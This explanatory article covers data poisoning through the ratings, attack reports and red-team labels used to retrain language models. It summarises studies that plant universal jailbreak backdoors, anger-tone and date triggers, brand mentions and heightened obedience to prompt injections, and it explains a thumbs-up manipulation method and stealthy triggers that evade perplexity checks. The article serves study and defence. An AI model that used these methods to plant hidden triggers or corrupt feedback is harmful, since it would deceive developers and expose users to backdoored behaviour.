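# Poisoning of the feedback and attack reports used to retrain AI models

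## How does what users submit end up in a model's training?

A large language model learns from text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This further training, called post-training, continues after a model's release. Developers collect ratings, conversations and reports of misuse, and use them to retrain both the models and the filters around them. Much of this material comes from people the developer neither employs nor knows.

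Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what the trained model does. The best-studied form plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a theme. A model with a backdoor passes ordinary safety tests because they do not contain the trigger. Poisoning can also have cruder aims, such as teaching a filter to block harmless requests.

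Two numbers describe most experiments in this field. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. The poisoning rate is the share of a training set that the attacker supplied, and interpreting it requires knowing which set was used. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which teach it to refuse. They calculate the poisoning rate as a share of the 4,500, so a rate of 2% is 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of all the examples used at that stage.

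### Three channels

A feedback channel is any route by which ratings, reports or conversations from users or contractors become training data. Most of what outsiders supply is ratings, attack reports or red-team data.

Users usually rate an answer by pressing a thumbs up or thumbs down button under it. The developer then gets a record with three parts, which *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes as a prompt, a response and a feedback label. The user writes the prompt and sets the label, and the model writes the response. The developer combines records from many users and periodically updates the model on them.

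An attack report is a prompt or conversation that a developer has recorded as an attack and kept for training a defence. A person may have submitted it, or an automatic monitor may have flagged it. The attack may be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. It may also be a prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that were hidden in material it reads, not given by its user.

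Suppose a security researcher finds that a line hidden in a shared document makes Google's assistant send a private file to a stranger, and reports it to Google's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes what happens next. Google staff reproduce the attack, check whether they already have it, sort it by technique and impact, and enter it in a catalogue. A tool called Simula then generates variants of the attack, which turns one report into many examples that the researcher didn't write. Engineers retrain their machine-learning defences on some of these variants and keep the rest for testing. They also use synthetic data of this kind to make Gemini itself better at ignoring hidden instructions.

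Red-team data consists of prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, the model's answers, and people's judgements of those answers. To produce it, a contractor writes a request for something harmful, the model gives two answers, and the contractor marks the less harmful one as better. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that in Anthropic's published dataset, which they and Sanderson's group both use, the same annotator chose each prompt and ranked the answers. They note that splitting the two jobs would be more robust, but that Anthropic's team had good results with one person doing both and did not explore splitting them.

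### What the developers disclose

OpenAI may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may still train on the entire conversation, not just the answer they rated. Business data is excluded by default, though OpenAI invites organisations to share feedback, evaluation data and API traffic (what their own software sends to the models). The article does not explain whether OpenAI trains on conversations that its monitors flag. The only data processing it describes is removing some personal information, which does not filter out dishonest ratings.

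Anthropic says more about flagged conversations. Its notice on model training lists among its sources the inputs and outputs that users submitted as feedback or opted to share, and those that the company flagged for violating its usage policy. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says Anthropic uses flagged conversations more narrowly, to detect violations and enforce the policy, which includes training models for its Safeguards team. This doesn't quite match the notice, under which Anthropic may use the same material at several stages, including the one that makes Claude "helpful and safe". It is unclear whether flagged attacks ever train Claude itself or only the classifiers that guard it, and whether a person confirms the flag first.

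Rating one of Claude's responses also sends Anthropic the whole conversation. Under the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the conversation for up to five years, removes its link to the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. A separate Anthropic article with the same title covers business customers, whose data the company does not train on unless they send feedback or otherwise agree. The owner of a team account can also switch off the rating buttons. Removing the link to the user's ID protects privacy, but it also removes the easiest way to notice if one account sent five hundred near-identical ratings, unless someone checks beforehand, and Anthropic describes no such check.

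At Google, people review user feedback before it is used for training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that when users who have turned off activity saving send feedback, they also share the last 24 hours of their chats. Specially trained teams review the feedback. Google keeps the reviewed data for up to three years and uses it to develop its machine-learning systems and to catch unsafe requests. Reviewers of ordinary chats also suggest better responses, from which Google's models learn, and Google says it uses chat data to update safety classifiers. Google says it reviews feedback to find and address the problems that users raise. This is real scrutiny, but reviewers who are checking whether an answer is bad may never consider whether the user is lying.

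All three companies make an exception for feedback when they otherwise exclude users' data from training. OpenAI may train on a conversation from an opted-out user once the user rates it, and Anthropic may do the same with a business customer's conversation. In *What happens when you send feedback*, Google promises not to train foundation models directly on users' content from Gemini Notebook, a research tool, unless they choose to give feedback. Accounts under Google Workspace, the company's office suite, are exempt even then. These rules exist to protect people who want to keep their data out of training, but they also show anyone who wants to get data in that giving feedback is a way to do it.

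Companies disclose more about how they train on attacks than about how much attack data they use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post on its browser agent, describes training updated models against newly discovered attacks, most of which come from OpenAI's own automated attacker. The company says it can also emulate techniques it sees outside adversaries using and add them to the same training process. Emulation gives outsiders less control over the training text than copying would, because OpenAI's own system writes it. Outsiders can also report attacks directly. OpenAI's bounty teams triage these reports, and the company accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time.

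OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose what share of their training data comes through any of these channels. Even if an experiment shows that a certain percentage of poisoned data is enough for an attack to work, outsiders can't work out how many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or reports that would be at any of the three companies.

### Why developers take the risk

New attacks first appear when people use a model, and a defence trained on older attacks tends to miss them, so a developer has reason to train on more than the material its own staff wrote. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that attackers publicly broke even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. They propose instead to watch for new jailbreaks and retrain an input filter on machine-generated variants of each one.

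The filter is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs safe or unsafe and can block them. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. Anthropic gave both kinds of error as reasons when it began asking consumers for their chats, promising in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) to detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations by mistake. Ordinary conversations matter at least as much as attacks for reducing false positives, because the classifier needs examples of people asking about dangerous subjects for good reasons, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, and a company cannot easily invent them all.

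OpenAI has been relying less on human attackers, at least for prompt injection. It argues in *GPT‑Red* (2026) that human testers cannot produce enough attacks, or varied enough ones, for training. OpenAI trained a model, GPT‑Red, to attack other models and used its output to train GPT‑5.6. In a replica of an earlier contest, GPT‑Red found successful attacks on GPT‑5.1 in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for the human testers. These are OpenAI's own figures, and prompt injection suits automation because a program can check whether an attack worked. If other kinds of attack show similar results, strangers will supply a smaller share of attack data. But in the same month OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, from $25,000 to $50,000, which suggests that it still expects outsiders to find problems that its automated testing misses.

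### Where the items go

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a model on what users submit. The developer takes a prompt paired with a good answer and adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that model $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples. Because the model is trained to copy the answer, whoever writes it has very direct influence. A better response suggested by one of Google's reviewers would suit this method, although Google does not name the method it uses.

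Preference pairs can go to a reward model, which learns from them to score answers. Let $y^+$ be the answer that people preferred, $y^-$ the one they rejected, and $r(x,y)$ the score. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss, as Sanderson and colleagues set it out, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

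In words: score the preferred answer above the rejected one.

The formula treats honest and false labels the same way, and a false label can change the model more. Suppose a reward model already scores a safe answer one point above a harmful one. If an annotator prefers the safe answer, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is 0.27 in size. If an annotator prefers the harmful answer, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap in proportion to a slope of 0.73, so one false label outweighs two honest ones on this pair.

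The reward model's scores then train the language model, commonly by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes new answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model towards higher scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the model has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the version that PPO started from, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. No person labels these new answers, so a false label reaches the language model only if the reward model has learned from it and applies what it learned to text that the annotator never saw.

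Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This loss trains the model to shift probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, relative to the starting model. It has the same form as the reward-model loss, but the language model's own change in probability replaces the score, so a false label affects the language model directly.

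A single thumb has no second answer to set against the one it judges. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) was built for such data. With $f = +1$ for a thumbs up and $f = -1$ for a thumbs down, Hillel and colleagues give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \sigma\!\left(f\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0(x)\right]\right)\right]$$

where $z_0$ is a baseline for how far the model has moved overall. In words: make answers that users liked more likely, and answers that they disliked less likely. Anthropic describes human reviewers evaluating several answers to one prompt, which would suit a reward model or DPO. It does not name the loss that consumers' thumbs feed, and neither do OpenAI and Google in their privacy notices. That ratings can change a deployed model is not in doubt, since OpenAI itself, as Hillel and colleagues note,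 disclosed in 2025 that user feedback carries a risk of sycophancy, the habit of flattering users.

Developers use attack reports mostly to train the safety classifier. They label the attacks unsafe, add harmless prompts labelled safe, and train the classifier to tell them apart. Retraining takes time, so Google also keeps a layer of hand-set policies and text patterns that engineers can change more quickly in a configuration file. Some defences for agents (models that act through tools) turn past attacks into security rules, which are written instructions that the defence applies to later requests. A bad report can then do harm without changing the model's weights.

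In practice, a developer fine-tunes a model, then trains it on preferences, and then puts a classifier in front of it. Sanderson and colleagues stress that each stage of post-training may draw on a different source that nobody has fully verified, so a model can pick up poisoned data from several unconnected attackers.

### What an outsider controls

| Who submits | Prompt | Answer | Label | Who checks it |
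|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user who rates an answer | The user writes it | The model writes it | The user sets it | Trained teams at Google; OpenAI and Anthropic describe no check |
| A person who reports an attack | The reporter writes it | The attacked model writes it | The developer sets it | Staff who reproduce the attack, according to Gavish; bounty teams at OpenAI |
| A user whose chat a monitor flags | The user writes it | The model writes it | The monitor or a reviewer sets it | Anthropic mentions a safety review and gives no details |
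| An annotator who red-teams a model | The annotator writes it | The model writes two | The annotator picks the better | No second annotator ranked the answers in the dataset that Rando and Tramèr use |

The model writes the answer in every row, but a user's prompt can almost entirely determine that answer if the model follows instructions. The model's role in writing the answers is therefore a weaker protection than it seems. Hillel and colleagues list it among the reasons people have regarded user feedback as low-risk.

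A person who reports an attack does not set the report's label but can predict it, because a report that survives the checks goes into training as "unsafe". The reporter can also choose any wording that the attack does not depend on. Reproducing the attack proves that it works, but not that all the text in the report is part of it, and a classifier trained on the report may learn from every word.

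Annotators have the most control because they choose both the prompt and its label. A malicious annotator can add a trigger to certain prompts, reverse the labels on only those, and label everything else honestly. Rando and Tramèr expected that even this attacker would find it harder to poison a model trained with PPO than one trained by supervised fine-tuning, because the PPO stage reuses the annotator's prompts but the reward model scores the responses.

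## What can a malicious annotator plant in a model?

Rando and Tramèr asked whether a dishonest annotator could plant a secret word that makes a model comply with any harmful request. They call this a universal jailbreak backdoor and compare the word to the Unix command that gives a user administrator rights. Earlier attacks on supervised fine-tuning had needed only about 100 poisoned examples, but their triggers had narrower effects, such as making a model speak badly of one named entity. An attacker with a universal trigger would not have to find a jailbreak for each new request.

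The attacker in their study has only an annotator's powers and ranks answers from a model that has not yet had safety training. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to the end of a harmful prompt and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker also wants the model to stay safe when the trigger is absent.

The false labels first have to corrupt the reward model. Write $y^+$ for the answer that an honest annotator would prefer, $y^-$ for the more harmful one, and $x+t$ for the prompt $x$ with the trigger $t$ added. The attacker wants

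$$r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-) \quad\text{but}\quad r(x+t,\,y^+) < r(x+t,\,y^-)$$

Training pushes the reward model to score the safer answer higher unless the trigger is present, because this pattern fits both the honest labels and the false ones. PPO then trains the language model to earn high scores from this reward model on the same prompts.

Collecting new annotations would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker. They took the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, about 42,500 preference pairs, added the trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs. They then trained two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

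### The reward model gives way quickly

The table shows each reward model's accuracy, the share of about 2,200 test pairs in which it scores the safer answer higher.

| Poisoned share of the pairs | Number of pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
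| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

With 212 poisoned pairs, the smaller model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. Those pairs were 0.5% of the total, both by calculation and in the paper's results table, though one sentence in the paper says 0.05%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed near 74% at every poisoning level, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary data would have noticed nothing wrong.

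A reward model that agrees with annotators 73% of the time would agree with them 27% of the time if the trigger reversed all its judgements. By that measure, the reversal is almost complete at 5% poisoning and about two-thirds complete at 0.5%. The larger model was no more resistant to the poisoning.

The attacker gained little by choosing triggers or examples carefully. Six other triggers, one of them a single character, worked about as well as the first. At a 3% poisoning rate, poisoning only the most harmful conversations reduced accuracy to 29.0%, compared with 38.2% when conversations were chosen at random. At 0.5%, random selection did more damage.

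### The chatbot holds out longer

A corrupted reward model does harm only once a language model is trained with it, and passing the backdoor on to the language model proved much harder than corrupting the reward model. Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to score the harmfulness of the final models' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. The universal backdoor appeared in both sizes of model at 5% poisoning and grew stronger at 10%. At 4%, the reward model was already close to full reversal, but the sample answers in the paper are still refusals or deflections. If every annotator labels the same number of pairs, 5% is one annotator in twenty. Rando and Tramèr concede that a 5% poisoning rate might be impractical for a real attacker.

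The main obstacle is that the language model has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reward it, and a model already fine-tuned to be harmless rarely does. A simplified case shows how much this matters. Suppose the model answers a triggered prompt harmfully with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses, the reward model scores the harmful answer higher by $\Delta$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of all prompts carry the trigger. The average push of training towards the harmful answer, measured on its log-odds, is then proportional to

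$$\varepsilon \, p(1-p)\, \Delta$$

If $p$ is 2%, then $p(1-p)$ is about 0.02, and if $p$ is 50%, it is 0.25. The push is about thirteen times weaker at the start than when the model has half learned the habit. Meanwhile, training rewards refusals on the other prompts, and the KL term penalizes any change. More poison helps the attacker in two ways. It puts the trigger in more prompts, and it widens $\Delta$, since Rando and Tramèr found that reward models trained on more poison preferred the harmful answers by larger margins. They also suggest that training on human preferences tolerates some false labels because honest annotators often disagree.

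Two changes made the attack work at a 3% poisoning rate. One was a second pass of PPO over the prompts, though the resulting backdoor was weaker than at 5%. The other was to poison only conversations about murder, which produced a trigger that worked well on that subject and poorly on others. A backdoor for one subject therefore needs less poisoned data than one meant to work on any subject.

When Rando and Tramèr trained the 7B model on the poisoned data using only supervised fine-tuning, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the trigger did not work on new prompts and topics. A likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce particular answers to particular prompts, while a reward model grades answers that no annotator has seen and so passes on something closer to a general rule. Rando and Tramèr take the result as confirmation that reinforcement learning makes the backdoor universal.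 The evidence may be weaker than that, because their fine-tuning normally included the helpfulness data, which would have diluted the poison. They had expected PPO to be harder to poison, and it did need more poisoned data, but once it picked up the backdoor, the trigger worked on a wider range of prompts. They published their poisoned models, and a later contest used newly trained ones with secret triggers for the entrants to find.

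### Red-team data is supposed to look harmful

A developer cannot find this attack by searching for harmful requests or answers, because red-team data consists of them. Anthropic's instructions to its crowdworkers make the problem worse. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the dataset, workers had to try to draw harmful answers out of the model and then choose the more harmful of each pair. The developer has to reverse that choice before using it to train a harmless model. A saboteur would therefore choose the milder answer, and a careless worker who misread the question would leave the same record.

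Anthropic kept only the comparisons in which the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference. This filter excludes hesitant judgments, but a dishonest worker can get past it by claiming a stronger preference.

Checking the labels against a clean reward model would also be laborious. Suppose a developer had one that was right 73% of the time, like the unpoisoned model above, and set aside every pair where it disagreed with the annotator. If 5% of labels were reversed, that would be about 29% of the dataset, and only one in eight of those pairs would be poisoned. If 0.5% were reversed, about one in 75 of the pairs set aside would be poisoned.

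The trigger is easier to look for, because a simple word count reveals a strange word at the end of 212 prompts. But an attacker does not have to use a strange word, or even add anything to the prompt.

### How much depends on the study's assumptions?

Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks the labels and that the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers. If different people did these jobs, the person ranking the answers could not insert a trigger, but could still use a word already in other people's prompts as a trigger. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with an attacker who only reverses labels. The attacker's aim is to make a model's answers longer, which costs money because companies commonly charge by length.

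Their method starts with pairs in which the shorter answer was labelled as better. It keeps the pairs whose answers a clean reward model scores as similarly safe, so that reversing the labels teaches the model little harmful behaviour. It then reverses the labels on the pairs with the largest gap in length. After they reversed 5% of the labels in a safety dataset and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, it gave longer answers than the clean model to 73.10% of prompts. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words), and the share of harmful answers rose only from 7.41% to 9.90%.

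Wang's group then reversed labels only where the question contained the word "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.15% of prompts with the word and 54.37% of prompts without it. The attack also changed answers to prompts without the word, which grew longer on average and were harmful 14.26% of the time, up from 8.49%. A developer's safety tests might well catch that increase in harmful answers.

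The attack also assumes that the attacker can read the entire dataset and choose the best pairs from it, but an annotator sees only the pairs they are assigned. When Wang and colleagues reversed labels at random among pairs where the shorter answer had won, the model gave longer answers to 57.09% of prompts, and its rate of harmful answers rose to 13.65%. This random attack is closer to what one annotator could do, but it is weaker and easier to notice than the selective one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes more generally that an attacker who reverses labels can only choose between answers that already exist, and that the effect on the trained model is indirect and hard to predict.

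Wang's group tried to clean the data by discarding the 5% of examples that the reward model fit worst. The share of longer answers fell to 65.31%, but harmful answers rose to 11.96%, presumably because the filter also removed honest labels that the model needed.

The assumption that PPO reuses the annotators' prompts matters more. If PPO used fresh prompts, none of them would contain a secret word, $\varepsilon$ would be zero, and training would never reward a harmful answer to a prompt containing one. Using separate prompts for the two stages should therefore protect well against a rare trigger, but would do little against "How", which is common in ordinary questions. DPO trains directly on the poisoned pairs, so it lacks this protection, which is one reason to expect it to be more sensitive. Some developers replace the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a program that checks the answer.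 As *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* notes, annotators then have no labels to falsify, although they could still have poisoned an earlier stage.

The answers in Anthropic's dataset came from other models, not from the LLaMA-2 models under attack, which could have made the attack look weaker or stronger than it is. In a live project, the annotator could learn which requests the model handles badly and concentrate on those. But a model that already refuses reliably may produce two refusals, leaving the annotator no harmful answer to prefer. The second possibility probably matters more now that developers collect feedback on models that have already had safety training.

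### A tone of voice as the trigger

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model help with violent requests whenever the user sounded angry, rather than only when the prompt contained a fixed word. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry remarks about sport, work, politics and other subjects, added a varied selection of these to violent prompts, and reversed the preference labels for those prompts. Then they tested the model with angry remarks that were not in its training data.

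At 1% poisoning, Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO answered 71.7% of these violent prompts harmfully, and at 10% it answered 85.6% harmfully. But a model poisoned with a fixed word rather than an angry tone also gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the same kind of prompts at 1% and 51.2% at 10%. The angry tone may therefore account for only about 24 percentage points at 1% poisoning and 34 at 10%.

The backdoor is also not very well hidden. Dutta and colleagues tested the model on 200 prompts that should not have triggered it, 50 of them violent requests without an angry remark. At 1% poisoning, the model gave harmful answers to about 47 of the 200 (24%). Either it complied with most of the plain violent requests, or many of its harmful answers were to harmless prompts. A developer would probably notice either problem. The fixed-word model did about as badly, so the cause is probably weak safety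 training in general rather than the angry trigger.

The anger trigger also worked with PPO at a 1% poisoning rate, well below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed. Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of violent prompts containing an angry remark it had not seen in training, compared with 43.7% for the version trained with a fixed-word trigger. The studies do not necessarily conflict. Violence is a narrower target than all harmful requests, and Rando and Tramèr also found narrow targets easier. The newer study also used smaller models and counted harmful answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr looked for a fall in reward scores.

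The angry tone makes the attack harder to detect. The fixed word raised the prompts' perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, by 59%, while the angry remarks raised it by 2.7%. Dutta's group asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the poisoned prompts. The model identified them better the more the group told it about the trigger, but a developer who suspects nothing would not know to look for anger.

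### Brand names, opinions and dates

An attacker may want publicity rather than jailbreaks. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to make 22 open models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. They added a common question asking for the model's opinion to 3% of the prompts in Anthropic's data, and had GPT-4o-mini work the chosen name into the preferred answers. An annotator could do this only by editing answers as well as ranking them. Anyone who publishes a preference dataset that developers then download could also do it.

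The attack's success depended heavily on the model and the name. Averaged over the four names, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 0.67 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 81.90 in Qwen-1.5-14B. In Llama-3-8B, the rise was 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. Fu and colleagues suggest several causes, including differences in the models' original training data, but an attacker could not have predicted these results. Most of the models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

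The trigger's wording also mattered. In an earlier version of the study, Fu's group repeated the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B with other triggers. A phrase unrelated to the conversation raised mentions of Tesla by 94 points, compared with 6 for the common question. Most of the triggers that worked best would look odd to someone reading the data, so an attacker may have to accept a weaker attack to keep it hidden.

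They also fitted a formula to the dose. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B it is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention the name and $r$ is the poisoned share of the pairs. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. The authors conclude that even a little poison can change behaviour dramatically. For small doses their own formula implies otherwise: at 0.1% poisoning, mentions would rise from about 0.06% of answers to 0.07%.

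The same benchmark includes an attack that requires only dishonest ranking. Fu's group added the trigger to 5% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities, and reversed the preference on one quality at a time. With the trigger present, helpfulness scores dropped by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty scores dropped by at most 12. At least with reversed labels alone, it seems easier to make a model unhelpful when the trigger appears than to make it dishonest.

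A backdoor can also be made to activate after a certain date. In another test, the researchers wrote the current year into every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for the honest pairs and 2024 or 2025 for the poisoned 3%. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the earlier years and 27 for the later ones. For 2026 and 2027, which appeared nowhere in this training data, it was 28 and 32. The model had evidently learned to behave differently in any year after 2023, not just in the two years used for poisoning. A lone annotator could hardly arrange this, because the honest prompts need dates too, but a developer whose software adds the date to every conversation would supply them.

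Changing a model's opinions has proved harder. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make models criticise AI, unasked, whenever a prompt concerned it, by poisoning 10% of the pairs used for DPO. The lower attack success rates suggested that the models' learned preference for the critical answers carried over only partly to what they wrote in reply to new prompts, even though DPO uses no separate reward model. One possible explanation is that DPO trains a model to favour one answer over another, which does not guarantee that it will write anything like the favoured answer.

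### Training a model to obey strangers

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, made models more vulnerable to prompt injection without relying on a particular word, tone or subject. Each of their poisoned prompts contains two unrelated tasks, joined as they would be in a prompt injection. The preferred answer does the second task and ignores the first. A model trained on enough of these examples becomes more likely to abandon its user's task when the text it is reading contains a new instruction.

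Shao and colleagues added 100 poisoned pairs to 1,000 clean ones and trained four open models with DPO. They then tested 49 combinations of a user's task and an injected task, using tasks such as summarising a text or detecting spam. Under their strict measure, an attack succeeds only if the model completes the injected task and neglects the user's. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score rose from 0.37 to 0.70 on one dataset and from 0.39 to 0.66 on Anthropic's. Falcon-7B's score rose by only 0.06 and 0.11. They suspect that models that follow instructions better are easier to corrupt this way.

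The looser measure also counts answers that complete both the injected task and the user's. By that measure, poisoning raised Llama's score from 0.56 to 0.71 on the first dataset. The clean model therefore already followed injected instructions more than half the time, and much of the poison's effect was to make Llama ignore the user's own request.

Ordinary capability tests would not reveal the change. Llama scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after clean training and 63.6% after poisoned training. On a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 76.6% to 75.3%. To have this effect, the poisoned examples had to show one instruction displacing another. When the researchers instead used a single secret word, as Rando and Tramèr had, the model became no easier to hijack.

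Developers who train models to resist prompt injection need examples much like these poisoned pairs, but with the opposite answer preferred. An annotator labeling that data could therefore produce poisoned pairs just by reversing the labels. Shao's group argues that a chatbot's users could do it too, by sending a prompt that contains an injection and approving the answer that follows it. The group added finished pairs directly to the training set in its experiments, so it did not test whether users could get enough pairs into it.

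## Can an ordinary user change a model with prompts and ratings alone?

An ordinary chatbot user can write prompts and rate answers thumbs up or thumbs down but, unlike an annotator, cannot write the answers that the developer trains on. Suppose a user wants the model to tell everyone that Apple has cancelled a new phone. The user can't upvote that claim until the model makes it, and the model won't make it if simply asked about Apple.

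If the user told the model to repeat the false sentence and then upvoted the result, the upvote would teach the model almost nothing, because a model that follows instructions would already comply almost every time. Hillel and colleagues found a way around this problem.

### Leaving the answer to chance

The attacker puts two statements in the prompt, one ordinary and one false, and asks the model to pick one at random. The attacker then presses thumbs up if the model gives the false statement and thumbs down if it gives the ordinary one. The developer receives the usual feedback records, containing answers the model actually wrote.

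To see why chance matters, suppose the prompt makes the model give the false statement with probability $p$ and the ordinary one otherwise. A thumbs up trains the model to raise $\log p$. Measured on the log-odds of the false statement, the strength of that push is

$$\frac{d \log p}{d \log \frac{p}{1-p}} = 1-p$$

If $p$ is 1, the push is zero, because there is no other answer to take probability from. The model also produces the false statement in only a fraction $p$ of the attacker's attempts, so the average push per attempt is proportional to $p(1-p)$, the same factor as in the simplified PPO example above. That factor peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. When $p$ is 0.99, it is about 0.01, or 25 times smaller. Pressing thumbs down on the ordinary statement as well doubles the average push but doesn't change the value of $p$ at which it is largest.

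In principle, the user could ask a plain question repeatedly until the model gave a rare answer. One upvote would move the model more in that case, since $1-p$ would be close to 1. But a model is very unlikely to produce the attacker's chosen falsehood by itself.

Real models come close enough to choosing evenly. A workshop poster by Hillel and colleagues reports that GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of attempts, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr-7B in 68%. Even at 68%, $p(1-p)$ is 0.22, not far below its maximum of 0.25. The researchers tested GPT-5 only to see whether a leading commercial model would respond as the attack requires, and did not try to poison it.

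All this concerns the model's response to the attacker's own prompt. Other people will not ask the model to choose at random, so the attack succeeds only if the new preference carries over to ordinary questions. A second version of the attack adds the ordinary question to the same prompt to help the preference carry over.

### Picking the falsehood from a list

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples, including 200 (10%) poisoned ones from the attacker, and took the honest feedback from UltraFeedback. They planted made-up facts about a nonexistent animal, false financial news, and code that skips the check on whether a website is genuine.

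No real user sent any of these prompts. The paper describes every answer as the model's own, but according to its appendix, a script assembled the training set from banks of prepared statements. The records imitate what a patient attacker could have collected.

In the multiple-choice test, the model had to choose between the planted statement and an ordinary one. It chose the invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the ordinary question. After the attack, it chose false financial news 80.7% of the time (86.7% according to the poster) and insecure code 53% of the time. The appendix describes three options for each coding question, so guessing would have scored about 33%.

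The team also tested a privileged attacker who could place finished examples directly in the training set, each pairing an ordinary question with a false answer. That attacker reached 97%, yet the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The score barely changed in the other experiments either, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the attack.

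Hillel's group takes the multiple-choice results as evidence that the model has absorbed the false facts, but the model may only have learned which of two statements to prefer when it sees both. The attack prompt shows it two statements and rewards it for giving one of them, and the test also shows it two statements and asks for one. The model could therefore do well on the test without becoming likely to bring up the false statement itself. A test in which the model writes its own answer can distinguish between these explanations.

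### When the model has to write its own answer

For the open-ended tests, the researchers removed the options and asked, for example, what the animal was. GPT-4o then gave each answer separate scores for repeating the planted claim and for subtler influence, weighted 70% and 30%. An answer counted as poisoned if the total reached 0.4, so hinting at the falsehood was not enough, since that could score at most 0.3. After the team refined GPT-4o's instructions, human reviewers checked a large sample of its verdicts and agreed with all of them.

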